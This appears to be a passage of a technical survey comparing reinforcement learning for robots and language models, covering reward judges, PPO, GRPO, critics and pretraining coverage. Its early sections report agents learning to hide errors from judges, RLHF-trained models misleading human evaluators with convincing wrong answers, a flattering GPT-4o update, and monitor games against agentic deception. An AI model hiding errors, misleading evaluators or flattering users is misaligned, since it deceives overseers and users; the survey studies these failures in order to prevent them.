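Training on this judge's comparisons teaches the agent to hide errors, although the judge would get twice as much value from an agent that shows them. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*: a policy looks better because the judge overestimates it more. A more suspicious judge would prevent it, because an empty log looks worse than a visible error once the judge thinks that more than a third of empty logs hide a failure. In their own version of the example, the trained agent stopped hiding errors at exactly the level of suspicion that the theory predicted.

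But a suspicious judge can cause a different problem. Suppose another package always installs correctly, but leaves an empty log unless the agent turns on detailed logging. The installation is worth 10 points with an empty log and 8 with a detailed one, because the judge dislikes reading long logs. If the judge believes that an empty log means success only 70% of the time, and that the agent did nothing the rest of the time, it values an empty log at 7 points. The agent therefore learns to produce the detailed log, which scores 8. Lang and colleagues call this *overjustification*: the agent gives up real value to keep the judge from underestimating its work.

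When RLHF picks a policy that looks better than the truly best one but is worse, at least one of two failures has provably occurred. Either judges overestimate the chosen policy's return more, on average, than they overestimate the best policy's, or they underestimate it less. This follows because a policy's apparent return minus its true return equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate, and that difference must be larger for the chosen policy. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. The theory also assumes that judges hold exact probabilities over whole trajectories, which real people do not.

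Developers could leave the judge's view as it is and correct for its limits when they interpret the feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) applies this idea to the robot hand. If developers know the judge believed the hand had grasped the object, they can credit the approval to grasping instead of hovering. In Lang and colleagues' toy experiments with a simulated judge, such a correction led to the best policy in three of four settings, one of them by luck, while ordinary RLHF never found it. The correction requires knowing what judges believe, and even that may not be enough. A successful installation looks the same to the judge whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so developers can't learn from the feedback how much the judge would mind the suppression.

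### Convincing wrong answers

The judge of a language model's answer can usually see the whole text but may lack the time or knowledge to assess it. Lang and Forré give the example of a mathematical proof that the judge is not competent to check.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested RLHF under these conditions. They used PPO to train two models of 7 billion parameters. One answered two-choice questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens and wrote an argument for each answer. Its reward came from either a general reward model trained on public votes between chatbots or a reward model trained on human judgements of this task. The other model wrote Python programs. Each problem had 34 tests on average, but the team rewarded programs for passing the two simplest, because people in a pilot study had checked programs with only two or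 three simple tests.

Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience judged outputs from before and after RLHF, without knowing which were which. The readers had the passage and three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Share of wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
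|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' outputs were hardly more likely to be correct than before, but evaluators approved them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators judged correctness less accurately than chance. The question-answering model argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied on tests they wrote themselves, and some incorrect programs passed all of them.

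These models are now several generations old, and later work has cast doubt on part of the result. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected the code and found that the reward models for the question task never received the passage. The policy received only its opening, which was too short to answer the question in 86% to 88% of cases. In most cases, then, neither model had the information to tell right answers from wrong ones, so training could reward little except persuasive style.

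Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer language model, and gave both the policy and the reward model full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and the shortened inputs, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains much of the original result, but the model also mattered. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain with the task-specific reward model.

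Another version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, includes a reply from Wen and colleagues, who say they withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model because real judges have no time to check long documents. But their evaluators had the passage, so the reward model had less information than the people it stood in for. The programming result seems more robust. Shortened inputs affected about a third of the problems, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

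### The flattering GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and withdrew it days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that this reward, together with changes involving memory and fresher data, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account separates the effects of the individual changes.

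Users who press thumbs-up can read the whole answer, but they can't yet see its consequences, such as how a decision the model encouraged will turn out. Their ratings can therefore favour replies that please in the short term.

OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of judgement. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test specifically for flattery and released the update because the users had liked it. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

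The case is good evidence that optimising for users' ratings can go wrong in a real product. It is weaker evidence about RLHF with paid raters, who have different instructions and no personal stake in the answer.

### More cameras for robots

Many robot teams now use vision-language models as judges, and these can make the same mistake as the people who watched the hand. Adding a camera can often fix a blind spot. *RMTL* (2026) has a vision-language model score each moment from six fixed viewpoints, because the gripper may hide the cube it is handling, and uses the average score as the reward.

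Averaging is a crude way to combine scores from different camera views. Suppose one camera shows a cube that seems to rest on another, while a second camera shows that the first cube is behind the other. The second view is enough to rule out stacking, but the average is halfway between the correct score and the wrong one.

*AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared averaging a reward model's scores from two camera views with having one model judge both views together. The scores estimate how far a task has progressed, from 0 to 1. For one group of camera angles on a cube-stacking task, the average error was 0.140 with one camera, 0.145 with the averaged scores of two, and 0.046 when one model judged both views together. Across four simulated tasks, joint judgement reduced the error by 41% to 69% compared with averaging. On a real robot, the reduction was about 21%. The joint model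 also received each camera's position and angle, which may account for part of the gain.

*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds a safeguard for situations unlike those the reward model was trained on. The model estimates progress once from the starting state and once from the goal. If the two estimates disagree, the system gives the new estimate little weight, so a falsely high score has less effect on training.

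Judging progress from video is still difficult. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that Google's model for directing robots assigned video frames to the correct one of five progress levels 57.4% of the time.

### Aids for judging text

For text, the equivalent of a second camera is evidence that doesn't come from the model's own account of its work, such as the result of running a program it wrote. Wen and colleagues' evaluators ran the programs but were still misled, because they relied on a few simple tests, which the policy had also trained on. When the team instead rewarded true correctness, which for programs meant passing all the tests, the models became more accurate and their remaining errors misled people far less often. Thorough tests therefore help, although a policy can learn to exploit those too.

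The judge can check factual answers against their sources. Chandna and colleagues' result suggests this matters a lot, although they gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model. People also need time to use a source. Reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes, but Wen and colleagues' readers had three. A tool that finds the relevant paragraph might help them more than access to the whole text.

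A second model can also criticise the answer, since confirming a fault that someone has pointed out is often easier than finding it. In 2024, Wen and colleagues listed critiques and debates between models among the possible aids for human judges, but noted that researchers had seldom tested such aids on subtle, misleading errors.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, trained a monitor model alongside the agent, so the monitor can adapt to new forms of deception. The monitor reads everything the agent did, including its tool use, and either accuses it of a specific deception or clears it. A separate verifier model checks this verdict against the record. In the idealised scoring rule, the monitor earns c points for a correct accusation, 0 for correctly clearing the agent and −c for anything else. Confirmed accusations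 reduce the agent's reward.

The verifier doesn't have to be perfect. A correct verdict is worth at least c points more than an incorrect one, so errors smaller than c/2 can't make the incorrect one score higher. Li and colleagues prove that honest behaviour is the only stable outcome if the penalty also outweighs what the agent gains by deceiving.

The experiment tested the method on agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Compared with the strongest alternative, the method improved success without deception by 15.3% on questions that required searching and by 39.8% on a simulated shopping task. It also worked when a weaker model monitored a stronger agent. But models did all the judging, so the experiment doesn't show that critics make people better judges.

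### Answers that nobody can lift

A developer who doubts that a robot has grasped a ball can tell it to lift. If the hand is only hovering in front of the ball, the ball won't move, even if it looks grasped on camera. Whether the ball moves is a physical fact that can be measured, though the developer still has to choose the right measurement. One robot arm raised the underside of a Lego brick by flipping the brick over instead of lifting it. Some text can be tested in a similar way. For example, a developer can check whether a program runs, and a computer can check a proof written in a formal language.

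Many answers have no such check. For the reading task, Wen and colleagues relied on three to five people to establish the right answers, and unlike the hurried judge, these people had no time limit. This works only if people can find the answer given enough time. More reading won't settle whether someone should leave a job, and the outcome may take months to appear and depend on much besides the advice.

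Critics have the same problem. A verifier can check an agent's record to see whether it ran a search it reported, but it can't tell from the record whether the agent's advice was wise. After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would account for more of the consequences, but users can still be satisfied with bad advice.

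## Choosing the learning algorithm

Once a reward exists, the engineer needs an algorithm that uses it to update the policy's weights. Simulated robots usually learn with PPO, which OpenAI also applied to language models. Many language-model developers have since dropped parts of PPO, and some are now putting those parts back.

### Updates that ruin the policy

A policy gradient is estimated by averaging over a limited number of runs, so the estimate is noisy. A robot may score well in one run because it placed its feet well or because its commands happened to be easy, and the estimate doesn't separate the two causes. Even an exact gradient gives only the direction for a small change to the policy, not how far to go.

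An update that is too large does more harm in RL than in learning from fixed examples. Fixed examples don't change after a bad update, so later updates can repair the damage. An RL policy, however, produces its own training data. If one update makes the walking robot fall on its first step, the next batch consists of thousands of falls and contains almost no information about walking.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO) tackled this problem in simulated swimming, hopping and walking. The method uses the old policy's data to estimate how much better a new policy would do:

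$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}\,A(s,a)\right]$$

The estimate gets worse as the two policies move apart, because the new one reaches situations that the old one never did. The paper proves that the new policy's true return is at least the estimate minus a penalty that grows with the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much the two policies' action probabilities differ. With a discount of 0.99, the penalty's coefficient is 39,600 times the largest advantage, so using this penalty would allow only tiny steps. TRPO instead maximises the estimate while keeping the average divergence per update below 0.01. Under this limit, if only one joint's targets changed, their centre could move by about 14% of their spread.

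An older method, the natural gradient, used a fixed penalty instead of a fixed limit. It did well on the easier tasks but, unlike TRPO, never learned to hop or walk forward.

### One PPO update with numbers

TRPO needs a fairly complicated calculation for every update. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the limit with a change to the objective itself. Let ρ be the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. PPO maximises the average of

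$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it, and ε is typically 0.2. PPO collects a batch of runs, makes several passes over it, and then discards it. The ratio is 1 at the start of the first pass and drifts as the weights change.

Suppose the old policy gave an action a probability of 0.20. These are four situations that could arise during the later passes:

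| Advantage | New probability | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Smaller term | Effect of this sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.23 | 1.15 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | Raises the probability further |
| +2 | 0.26 | 1.30 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
| −2 | 0.14 | 0.70 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | None |
| −2 | 0.26 | 1.30 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −2.6 | Lowers the probability |

In the second and third rows, the policy has already moved more than 20% in the desired direction. The smaller term is then a constant, so its gradient is zero. In the last row, the policy has moved in the wrong direction. Taking the minimum keeps the gradient nonzero there, so the update can reverse the change. Clipping doesn't strictly limit how far the policy moves, because all actions share the same weights, so updates from other samples can still push this probability further.

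On seven simulated robot tasks, Schulman and colleagues found that limiting how much each update changes the policy mattered much more than the exact form of the limit. They scaled scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, and every version with some limit, whether by clipping or by a KL penalty, averaged at least 0.62. With no limit, the average was −0.39, because on one task training left the policy far worse than random.

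### What the critic adds

PPO also needs advantages, which roboticists usually estimate with a critic. After a single step, the critic's predicted values already allow an estimate:

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Suppose the robot is tipping over in a state the critic values at 1.50. It puts out a foot, receives a reward of 0.01 and lands in a state the critic values at 1.80. With a discount of 0.99, δ is 0.01 + 0.99 × 1.80 − 1.50, or about 0.29. The algorithm therefore credits the step a fiftieth of a second after it happens. Without a critic, it would have to add up the rewards of the next few hundred steps, which also depend on every later action.

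The drawback is that the critic's errors enter the estimate. *Generalised advantage estimation* (GAE) lets the engineer choose how far to rely on it:

$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

At λ = 0, the estimate uses one actual reward and then relies on the critic. At λ = 1, it uses the actual rewards up to the end of the run, and the critic supplies only a baseline. A lower λ usually means less noise and more systematic error.

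Rewards at every step make a critic easier to train. A walking robot's critic gets 1,000 rewards in 20 seconds and can soon learn that reward drops after the robot tips. A language model's critic usually gets one reward per response, so it needs many responses to learn which prefixes tend to lead to high rewards.

A robot's critic also takes little compute, because the networks are small. Schulman and colleagues' policy network, for example, had two layers of 64 units. But a language model's critic is usually about as large as the model itself.

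### The case for something simpler

Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Back to Basics* that PPO guards against problems that hardly arise with a pretrained language model. A robot's policy starts out random, so its gradients are noisy and a large update can ruin the policy. A pretrained model puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each point, however large its vocabulary. Its gradients should therefore be less noisy, and reducing the noise further should not be worth the systematic error this introduces.

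Their measurements fit this argument. The reward fell steadily as they lowered λ from 1 to 0, which made the method rely more on the critic's predictions. Clipping affected less than 5% of each batch on average, and removing it helped slightly.

They then tried REINFORCE, a policy-gradient method from 1992 with no clipping and no critic. It treats the whole response as one action and subtracts a running average of past rewards. A variant called RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several responses to each prompt and compares each one with the average of the others. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's output to a reference response, in per cent:

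| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| PPO without clipping, λ = 1 | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| REINFORCE with running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The largest gaps probably exaggerate PPO's weakness. On the Llama dialogues, its responses averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four responses, which suggests the PPO run had gone wrong. The summaries are a fairer test, and the simplest method still beat PPO on them by three points. But all of these responses were short, and the team scored them with reward models, so the experiments provide little evidence about agents that write tens of thousands of tokens.

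### GRPO and the group baseline

Like RLOO, GRPO has no critic, but it keeps PPO's clipping. Lambert notes that making several attempts from an identical starting point is natural for a language model but awkward for a robot.

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a question, two are correct, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1. The success rate is the same as in the earlier example with four correct responses out of 16, so GRPO's advantages are again +1.73 and −0.58. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other seven responses, so a correct response gets 1 − 1/7 = +0.86 and a wrong one gets 0 − 2/7 = −0.29. GRPO's advantages here are just RLOO's multiplied by a constant of about two.

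However, that factor depends on the question. Dividing by the standard deviation triples the advantages if one response in eight is correct and doubles them if four are. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division. Lambert points out that this also reduces the weight of hard questions with only one correct response, which may be the most useful.

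If all eight responses fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The same happens if all eight succeed. If the model solves a question 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight contain no success, compared with only 10% if it solves the question 25% of the time. One remedy is *dynamic sampling*, which drops groups whose rewards are all the same and draws other questions to fill the batch. This avoids wasted updates but doesn't recover the compute already used to write the responses, and it can't help with a question that the model never solves.

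### Where critics pay off again

After DeepSeek-R1, open-source developers largely abandoned critics. In *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this was the right choice. In more than 1,200 training runs, they compared PPO's and GRPO's advantage estimates while keeping the rest of the objective the same. The runs covered simulated control tasks, mathematics problems and a *terminal agent*, a language model that completes tasks by running commands on a computer.

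Whether PPO or GRPO did better depended mainly on the batch size, the number of trajectories behind each update. On the terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points with batches of 128 and 512, and the two tied at 2,048. In mathematics, the best PPO version led by 1.9 to 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 16, but GRPO matched or beat every PPO version with batches of 1,024 or more.

Wei and colleagues explain this with two properties of a gradient estimate. Its alignment c is how closely its average direction matches the true gradient, with 1 as a perfect match. Its noise scale ν measures how much single trajectories scatter around that average. With a batch of B trajectories, the expected match is about

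$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

Suppose PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 500, and GRPO has c = 1 and ν = 4,000. With 512 trajectories, PPO's match is 0.57 and GRPO's is 0.34. With 65,536 trajectories, PPO has almost reached its ceiling of 0.80, while GRPO is at 0.97. GRPO overtakes PPO because more data averages out noise but can't correct the systematic errors of PPO's critic.

Longer runs are noisier. On HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, GRPO's noise scale rose from 144 for runs of 5 actions to 4,032 for runs of 200. At 200 actions, PPO with light reliance on its critic still performed best with the largest batch, 65,536 runs. The team had replaced the usual per-step rewards with a single reward at the end, so the result reflects the length of the task rather than how often rewards are given.

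Ahmadian and colleagues' results are consistent with this, because a critic helps least when responses are short. For the terminal agent, PPO with a batch size of 128 matched GRPO with a batch size of 512 while using about a quarter of the compute (91 GPU-hours against 342). At a batch size of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO with 18% to 29% less compute.

Wei and colleagues trained the critics in advance and showed them information hidden from the policy, such as the reference solution or the tests that would grade the task. A critic without these advantages might do worse. In mathematics experiments, Kazemnejad and colleagues found that an ordinary critic was barely better than chance at ranking next steps. The terminal results are also limited to one 4-billion-parameter model and one training run per setting.

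A small network may provide a critic's benefits with less compute. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) trains one to estimate value from the policy's internal activity. On average, this method beat PPO with a full-sized critic on two models, though PPO did slightly better at coding on one of them.

### Clipping in long runs

Clipping mattered more in long reasoning runs than its 5% share of short ones suggested. With ε = 0.2, a token's probability can rise from 0.01 only to 0.012 before its gradient vanishes, while a token at 0.90 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Clipping therefore limits how much more likely unusual tokens can become, including those that begin a new line of reasoning.

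Over many updates, the policy can come to give nearly all its probability to a few continuations, which is called *entropy collapse*. Its responses to a question then look alike, so GRPO has little to compare. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a search agent that collapsed by step 30. DAPO, a widely used revision of GRPO, raises the upper clipping limit but not the lower one. *APPO* (2026) lists this and dynamic sampling among four changes that DAPO made to counter collapse and instability.

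Two later methods change the clipping. CISPO limits the weight on each token's gradient but never sets the gradient to zero, so rare tokens keep contributing. GSPO clips a single ratio for the whole response, the geometric mean of its tokens' ratios. This helps with *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. A small change in such a model can send a token through different sub-networks and sharply change its probability, and averaging over the response dampens this effect. Verma credits GSPO with stopping the training collapses that per-token ratios had caused in these models.

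### Reusing experience on real robots

PPO and GRPO discard their data after a few passes. This suits a simulator that produces 147 million decisions in 20 minutes, but not a real robot, which makes at most 180,000 an hour and wears out with use. When Haarnoja and colleagues taught a real robot to walk in two hours, they used a version of *soft actor-critic*, an algorithm that keeps its old data.

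Soft actor-critic stores every step in a *replay buffer* as a state, an action, a reward and the next state. It trains a critic for Q(s, a) on random samples from the buffer, using the target

$$r + \gamma\big[Q(s',a') - \alpha\log\pi(a'\mid s')\big]$$

Here s′ is the stored next state, and a′ is a new action drawn from the current policy. The last term is a bonus for randomness, which keeps the robot exploring. The policy learns to choose actions that score highly on Q plus the same bonus.

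Old steps remain usable because physics determines the reward and next state after an action, whichever policy chose it. A step from the robot's first minute still shows what happens when a joint moves from a given position. Methods that learn from another policy's data are called *off-policy*. A policy gradient, however, is an average over what the current policy does, so data from an old policy gives the wrong average.

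The drawback is that the policy depends heavily on the critic. If the critic's estimate Q is too high for an action that the buffer hardly covers, the policy will favour that action, and the inflated value will spread to earlier states through the targets. A robot can try the action and correct the error, but it may fall.

### Stale data in large language-model runs

Generating fresh data takes more compute with a language model than with a walking simulator. In Wei and colleagues' terminal runs, generating trajectories took about 80% of GRPO's compute. Response lengths also vary widely. If one response in a batch runs to 100,000 tokens and the rest stop at 10,000, most processors sit idle until the long one finishes.

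Developers therefore split the hardware so that some processors generate responses all the time while others update the model with whatever is finished. By the time a response is used in an update, the policy has changed several times, so the data is slightly off-policy. Wei and colleagues allowed a lag of up to four policy versions for the terminal agent.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) tested a more extreme arrangement, in which the processors generating responses receive new weights in the middle of a response, so one version of the model may begin a sentence and the next may finish it. This arrangement reached about the same final performance as generating a large batch and then making several updates from it, but needed much less compute to get there. A maximum lag of eight updates worked best.

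The usual correction is *importance sampling*, which is much older than language models. PPO's ratio is an example of it. If the current policy is 1.5 times as likely to choose a token as the policy that wrote it, the token gets 1.5 times the weight. An exact correction for a whole response would multiply the ratios of all its tokens. A thousand ratios of 1.01 multiply to about 21,000, so a single response could outweigh the rest of the batch. In practice, developers weight each token separately and accept some error.

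Researchers also limit the importance weights. *Truncated importance sampling* caps them, often at 2, so a token whose probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.30 gets a weight of 2 instead of 3. Wei and colleagues instead ignored tokens whose probability ratio was below 0.5 or above 5. These methods work for data that is a few updates old. They would not let a language model learn from its first day's responses weeks later, the way a robot can learn from old data in its replay buffer.

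Large language models also have a mismatch because the software that generates text and the software that trains the model round numbers differently. The two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token even with identical weights, so the ratios differ from 1 before any update. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's last layer with 32-bit numbers in both programs, their predicted success rate for unlimited training rose from 52% to 61%. A small robot policy that runs and trains on one graphics processor largely avoids this problem.

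### What decides success at scale

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on finding out which choices matter in long runs. They fitted the success rate R on held-out problems to a curve in the compute C:

$$R = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

R₀ is the starting success rate, A is the ceiling, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. C_mid is the amount of compute at which the model has made half of its total gain. (A and B do not stand for advantage or batch size here.) With R₀ = 0.2, A = 0.6 and B = 1, the success rate is 0.4 at C_mid and 0.5 at three times that compute.

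The curve separates methods that learn faster from methods that end up better, which a short comparison can confuse. The type of clipping, the numerical precision and the batch size all changed the ceiling. Among the clipping methods, CISPO and GSPO both reached clearly higher ceilings than DAPO. Details that many papers have discussed, such as whether to divide by the standard deviation or how to order the problems, mostly changed the learning speed.

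A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run closely predicted the result at 100,000, but that is only a doubling. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds forecasts reliable to about a doubling of compute in mathematics, but less reliable in coding and planning. The ceiling is also an extrapolation, since most training runs stop well before the curve flattens.

The choice of model can matter more than the choice of algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that in a study by Khatri and colleagues, a larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed an 8-billion-parameter model using one sixth of the smaller model's RL compute.

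On a fixed compute budget, however, a larger model leaves less compute for everything else. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm and Kao (2026) compared ways of dividing such budgets between generating responses, updating the model and running a reward model. With rewards from simple rules, a 3-billion-parameter model earned the most reward when about 72% of the compute went to updates. With a process reward model, the best share was about 44%, partly because scoring the steps also used compute. The choice of reward hardly affected accuracy on mathematics tests. The best runs scored between 69.8% and 71.4%, a gap that could easily be due to chance with only 500 test questions.

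## Starting from a pretrained policy

Every algorithm in the previous section improves a policy by comparing actions it has already tried, so a lot depends on what the policy does before training starts. A walking robot usually starts from random weights, while a question-answering model starts from a network that has already learned to write. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) now give some robots a pretrained start too, so researchers can ask which practices in language-model training are due to text and which are due to pretraining.

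### Finding something to reward

A robot whose policy has random weights twitches and falls over. It still learns to walk, because a hand-written walking reward gives partial credit at every time step. Under Rudin and colleagues' formula, a robot that should move at 1 metre per second earns about 0.02 points a second for standing still and 0.04 for moving forward at a tenth of that speed. The algorithm can learn from even this small difference, and many such improvements lead from twitching to walking.

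A sparse reward doesn't guide the policy toward success, so the policy has to succeed by chance before it can learn from the reward. In *EXPO-FT*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) trained real robot arms with a reward of 1 for a finished task and 0 otherwise. One of the methods they tested, HIL-SERL, starts without a pretrained policy, although a person can step in and correct the robot. After the standard amount of training, it picked up a cube in 0 of 30 attempts and made a pool shot in 1 of 30. More training raised these to 27 and 13. A VLA trained only to imitate demonstrations succeeded 22 and 23 times on the same tasks. Dong and colleagues' own method starts RL only once the policy succeeds in roughly 40% of attempts.

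A simplified calculation shows why the starting success rate matters so much. Suppose a single adjustable number z sets the probability p of a correct response, and a correct response earns 1 point. The expected reward is then p itself, and its gradient is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad \frac{dp}{dz}=p(1-p)$$

At p = 3.5% the gradient is about 0.034, and at p = 0.5% it is about 0.005, so learning starts seven times more slowly in the second case. Learning speeds up as successes become more common. If p is practically zero, the policy never produces a success and the algorithm has nothing to reinforce.

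Fan Chen, Audrey Huang and colleagues argue in *The Coverage Principle* (2025) that a pretrained model's *coverage*, the probability it gives to good responses, determines whether later training succeeds. They also argue that next-token prediction error, the usual measure of pretraining, is often a poor guide to coverage. However, a model can improve on a question it has never solved by practicing on questions it sometimes solves, because it uses the same weights for every prompt.

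### Changing the odds before RL

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tested the coverage idea in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* by changing the starting probability of the target output. In their simplest task, a model had to produce one particular 14-word film quotation. They left one version of each model unmodified, trained a second on a mixture of quotations in which the target made up a fifth of the samples, which raised its probability, and trained a third away from the target until it practically never appeared. Then they ran RL with a sparse reward for producing the quotation, slightly reduced for any extra text.

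The table gives the percentage of 10,000 samples that contained the quotation, before and after RL:

| Model | Probability raised | Unmodified | Probability suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8 → 100.0 | 0.00 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.75 → 99.6 | 3.52 → 99.9 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.04 → 98.7 | 0.48 → 10.0 | 0.00 → 0.00 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 7.96 → 92.5 | 0.31 → 0.71 | 0.00 → 0.00 |

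The results tracked each model's starting probability of writing the quotation, not its size. The largest unmodified model never wrote the quotation and never learned it. Qwen2-7B made almost no progress for about 40 training steps and then improved rapidly, as the calculation above suggests.

Clay and colleagues then replaced the sparse reward with a dense one based on *edit distance*, the number of characters one would have to insert, delete or change to turn the output into the target. With the dense reward, the unmodified Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% instead of 10.0%, and Qwen2-1.5B reached 7.0% instead of 0.71%. Qwen3-8B stayed at zero. However, the Qwen3-1.7B version with a raised starting probability reproduced the exact quotation less often than under the sparse reward, probably because a near copy already received most of the reward.

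#### One competition problem

The second task was a problem from the 2025 AIME. It asks how many pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy

$$12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$$

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). Setting the first factor to zero gives 67 pairs, and setting the second to zero gives 51. Both sets include x = y = 0, so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

For the dense reward, a language model with 32 billion parameters checked each solution for five milestones, from setting up the algebra to subtracting the pair that had been counted twice. The milestones earned 0.05, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.25 points. Clay and colleagues made the later ones worth more so that the policy would not stop after the easy steps. The correct answer earned 1 point, and 118, the answer one gets by forgetting that subtraction, earned 0.6. The reward subtracted points for repeating the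 same reasoning and for leaving out a final answer. The correct answer always earned the most, so the partial credit did not change which response was best.

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and sampled 128 solutions from each version. The percentages with the right answer were:

| | Probability raised | Unmodified | Probability suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 26.6 | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| After RL with the sparse reward | 85.9 | 10.2 | 0.0 |
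| After RL with the dense reward | 86.7 | 92.2 | 0.0 |

With the dense reward, the suppressed model's average reward still climbed to about 0.6, which is the reward for answering 118 or for passing all five milestones with another wrong answer. The model had apparently relearned most of the working, but not the final number that the earlier training had made less likely.

### Whether RL adds abilities

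Clay and colleagues present the jump from 3.9% to 92.2% as evidence against a well-known claim in a 2025 paper by Yue, Chen and colleagues, *Does reinforcement learning really incentivize reasoning capacity in LLMs beyond the base model?* That study measured *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct. Models trained with RLVR did better when k was small, but the models without RL training caught up as k grew. This suggests that RL mostly makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already find.

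The AIME result fits that view better than Clay and colleagues allow. If a model solves a problem 3.9% of the time, its chance of at least one success in 64 attempts is

$$1-(1-0.039)^{64}\approx 0.92$$

So the untrained model with 64 attempts does about as well as the trained model with one. By Yue and colleagues' measure, the model could already solve the problem before training, and the dense reward usefully made a rare success reliable but didn't add a new ability.

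A better test is a behaviour that the starting model never shows. The closest case in the experiments is Qwen3-8B, which never produced the film quotation in 10,000 samples, and the dense reward failed there too. Coverage doesn't fully explain the results, though. With a sparse reward, Qwen2-7B went from 3.5% to 99.9% on the quotation, whereas the model on the AIME problem started at 3.9% and stalled near 10%. It is unclear why the two runs differed, but part of the reason may be that long solutions make it harder to tell which tokens deserve credit.

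Walking robots show that RL can, in principle, teach a policy behavior that it almost never produces at the start. A random policy would not walk steadily for 20 seconds in any realistic number of attempts. RL can still teach it to walk because the robot's reward gives useful partial credit in almost any state. Clay and colleagues got equally good partial credit for a single problem by listing the steps of a solution they already knew. Process reward models should do this for any problem, but the two that Tiwari and colleagues used as the only reward ended up rewarding wrong or empty solutions. The practical obstacle for language models is the lack of a trustworthy dense reward.

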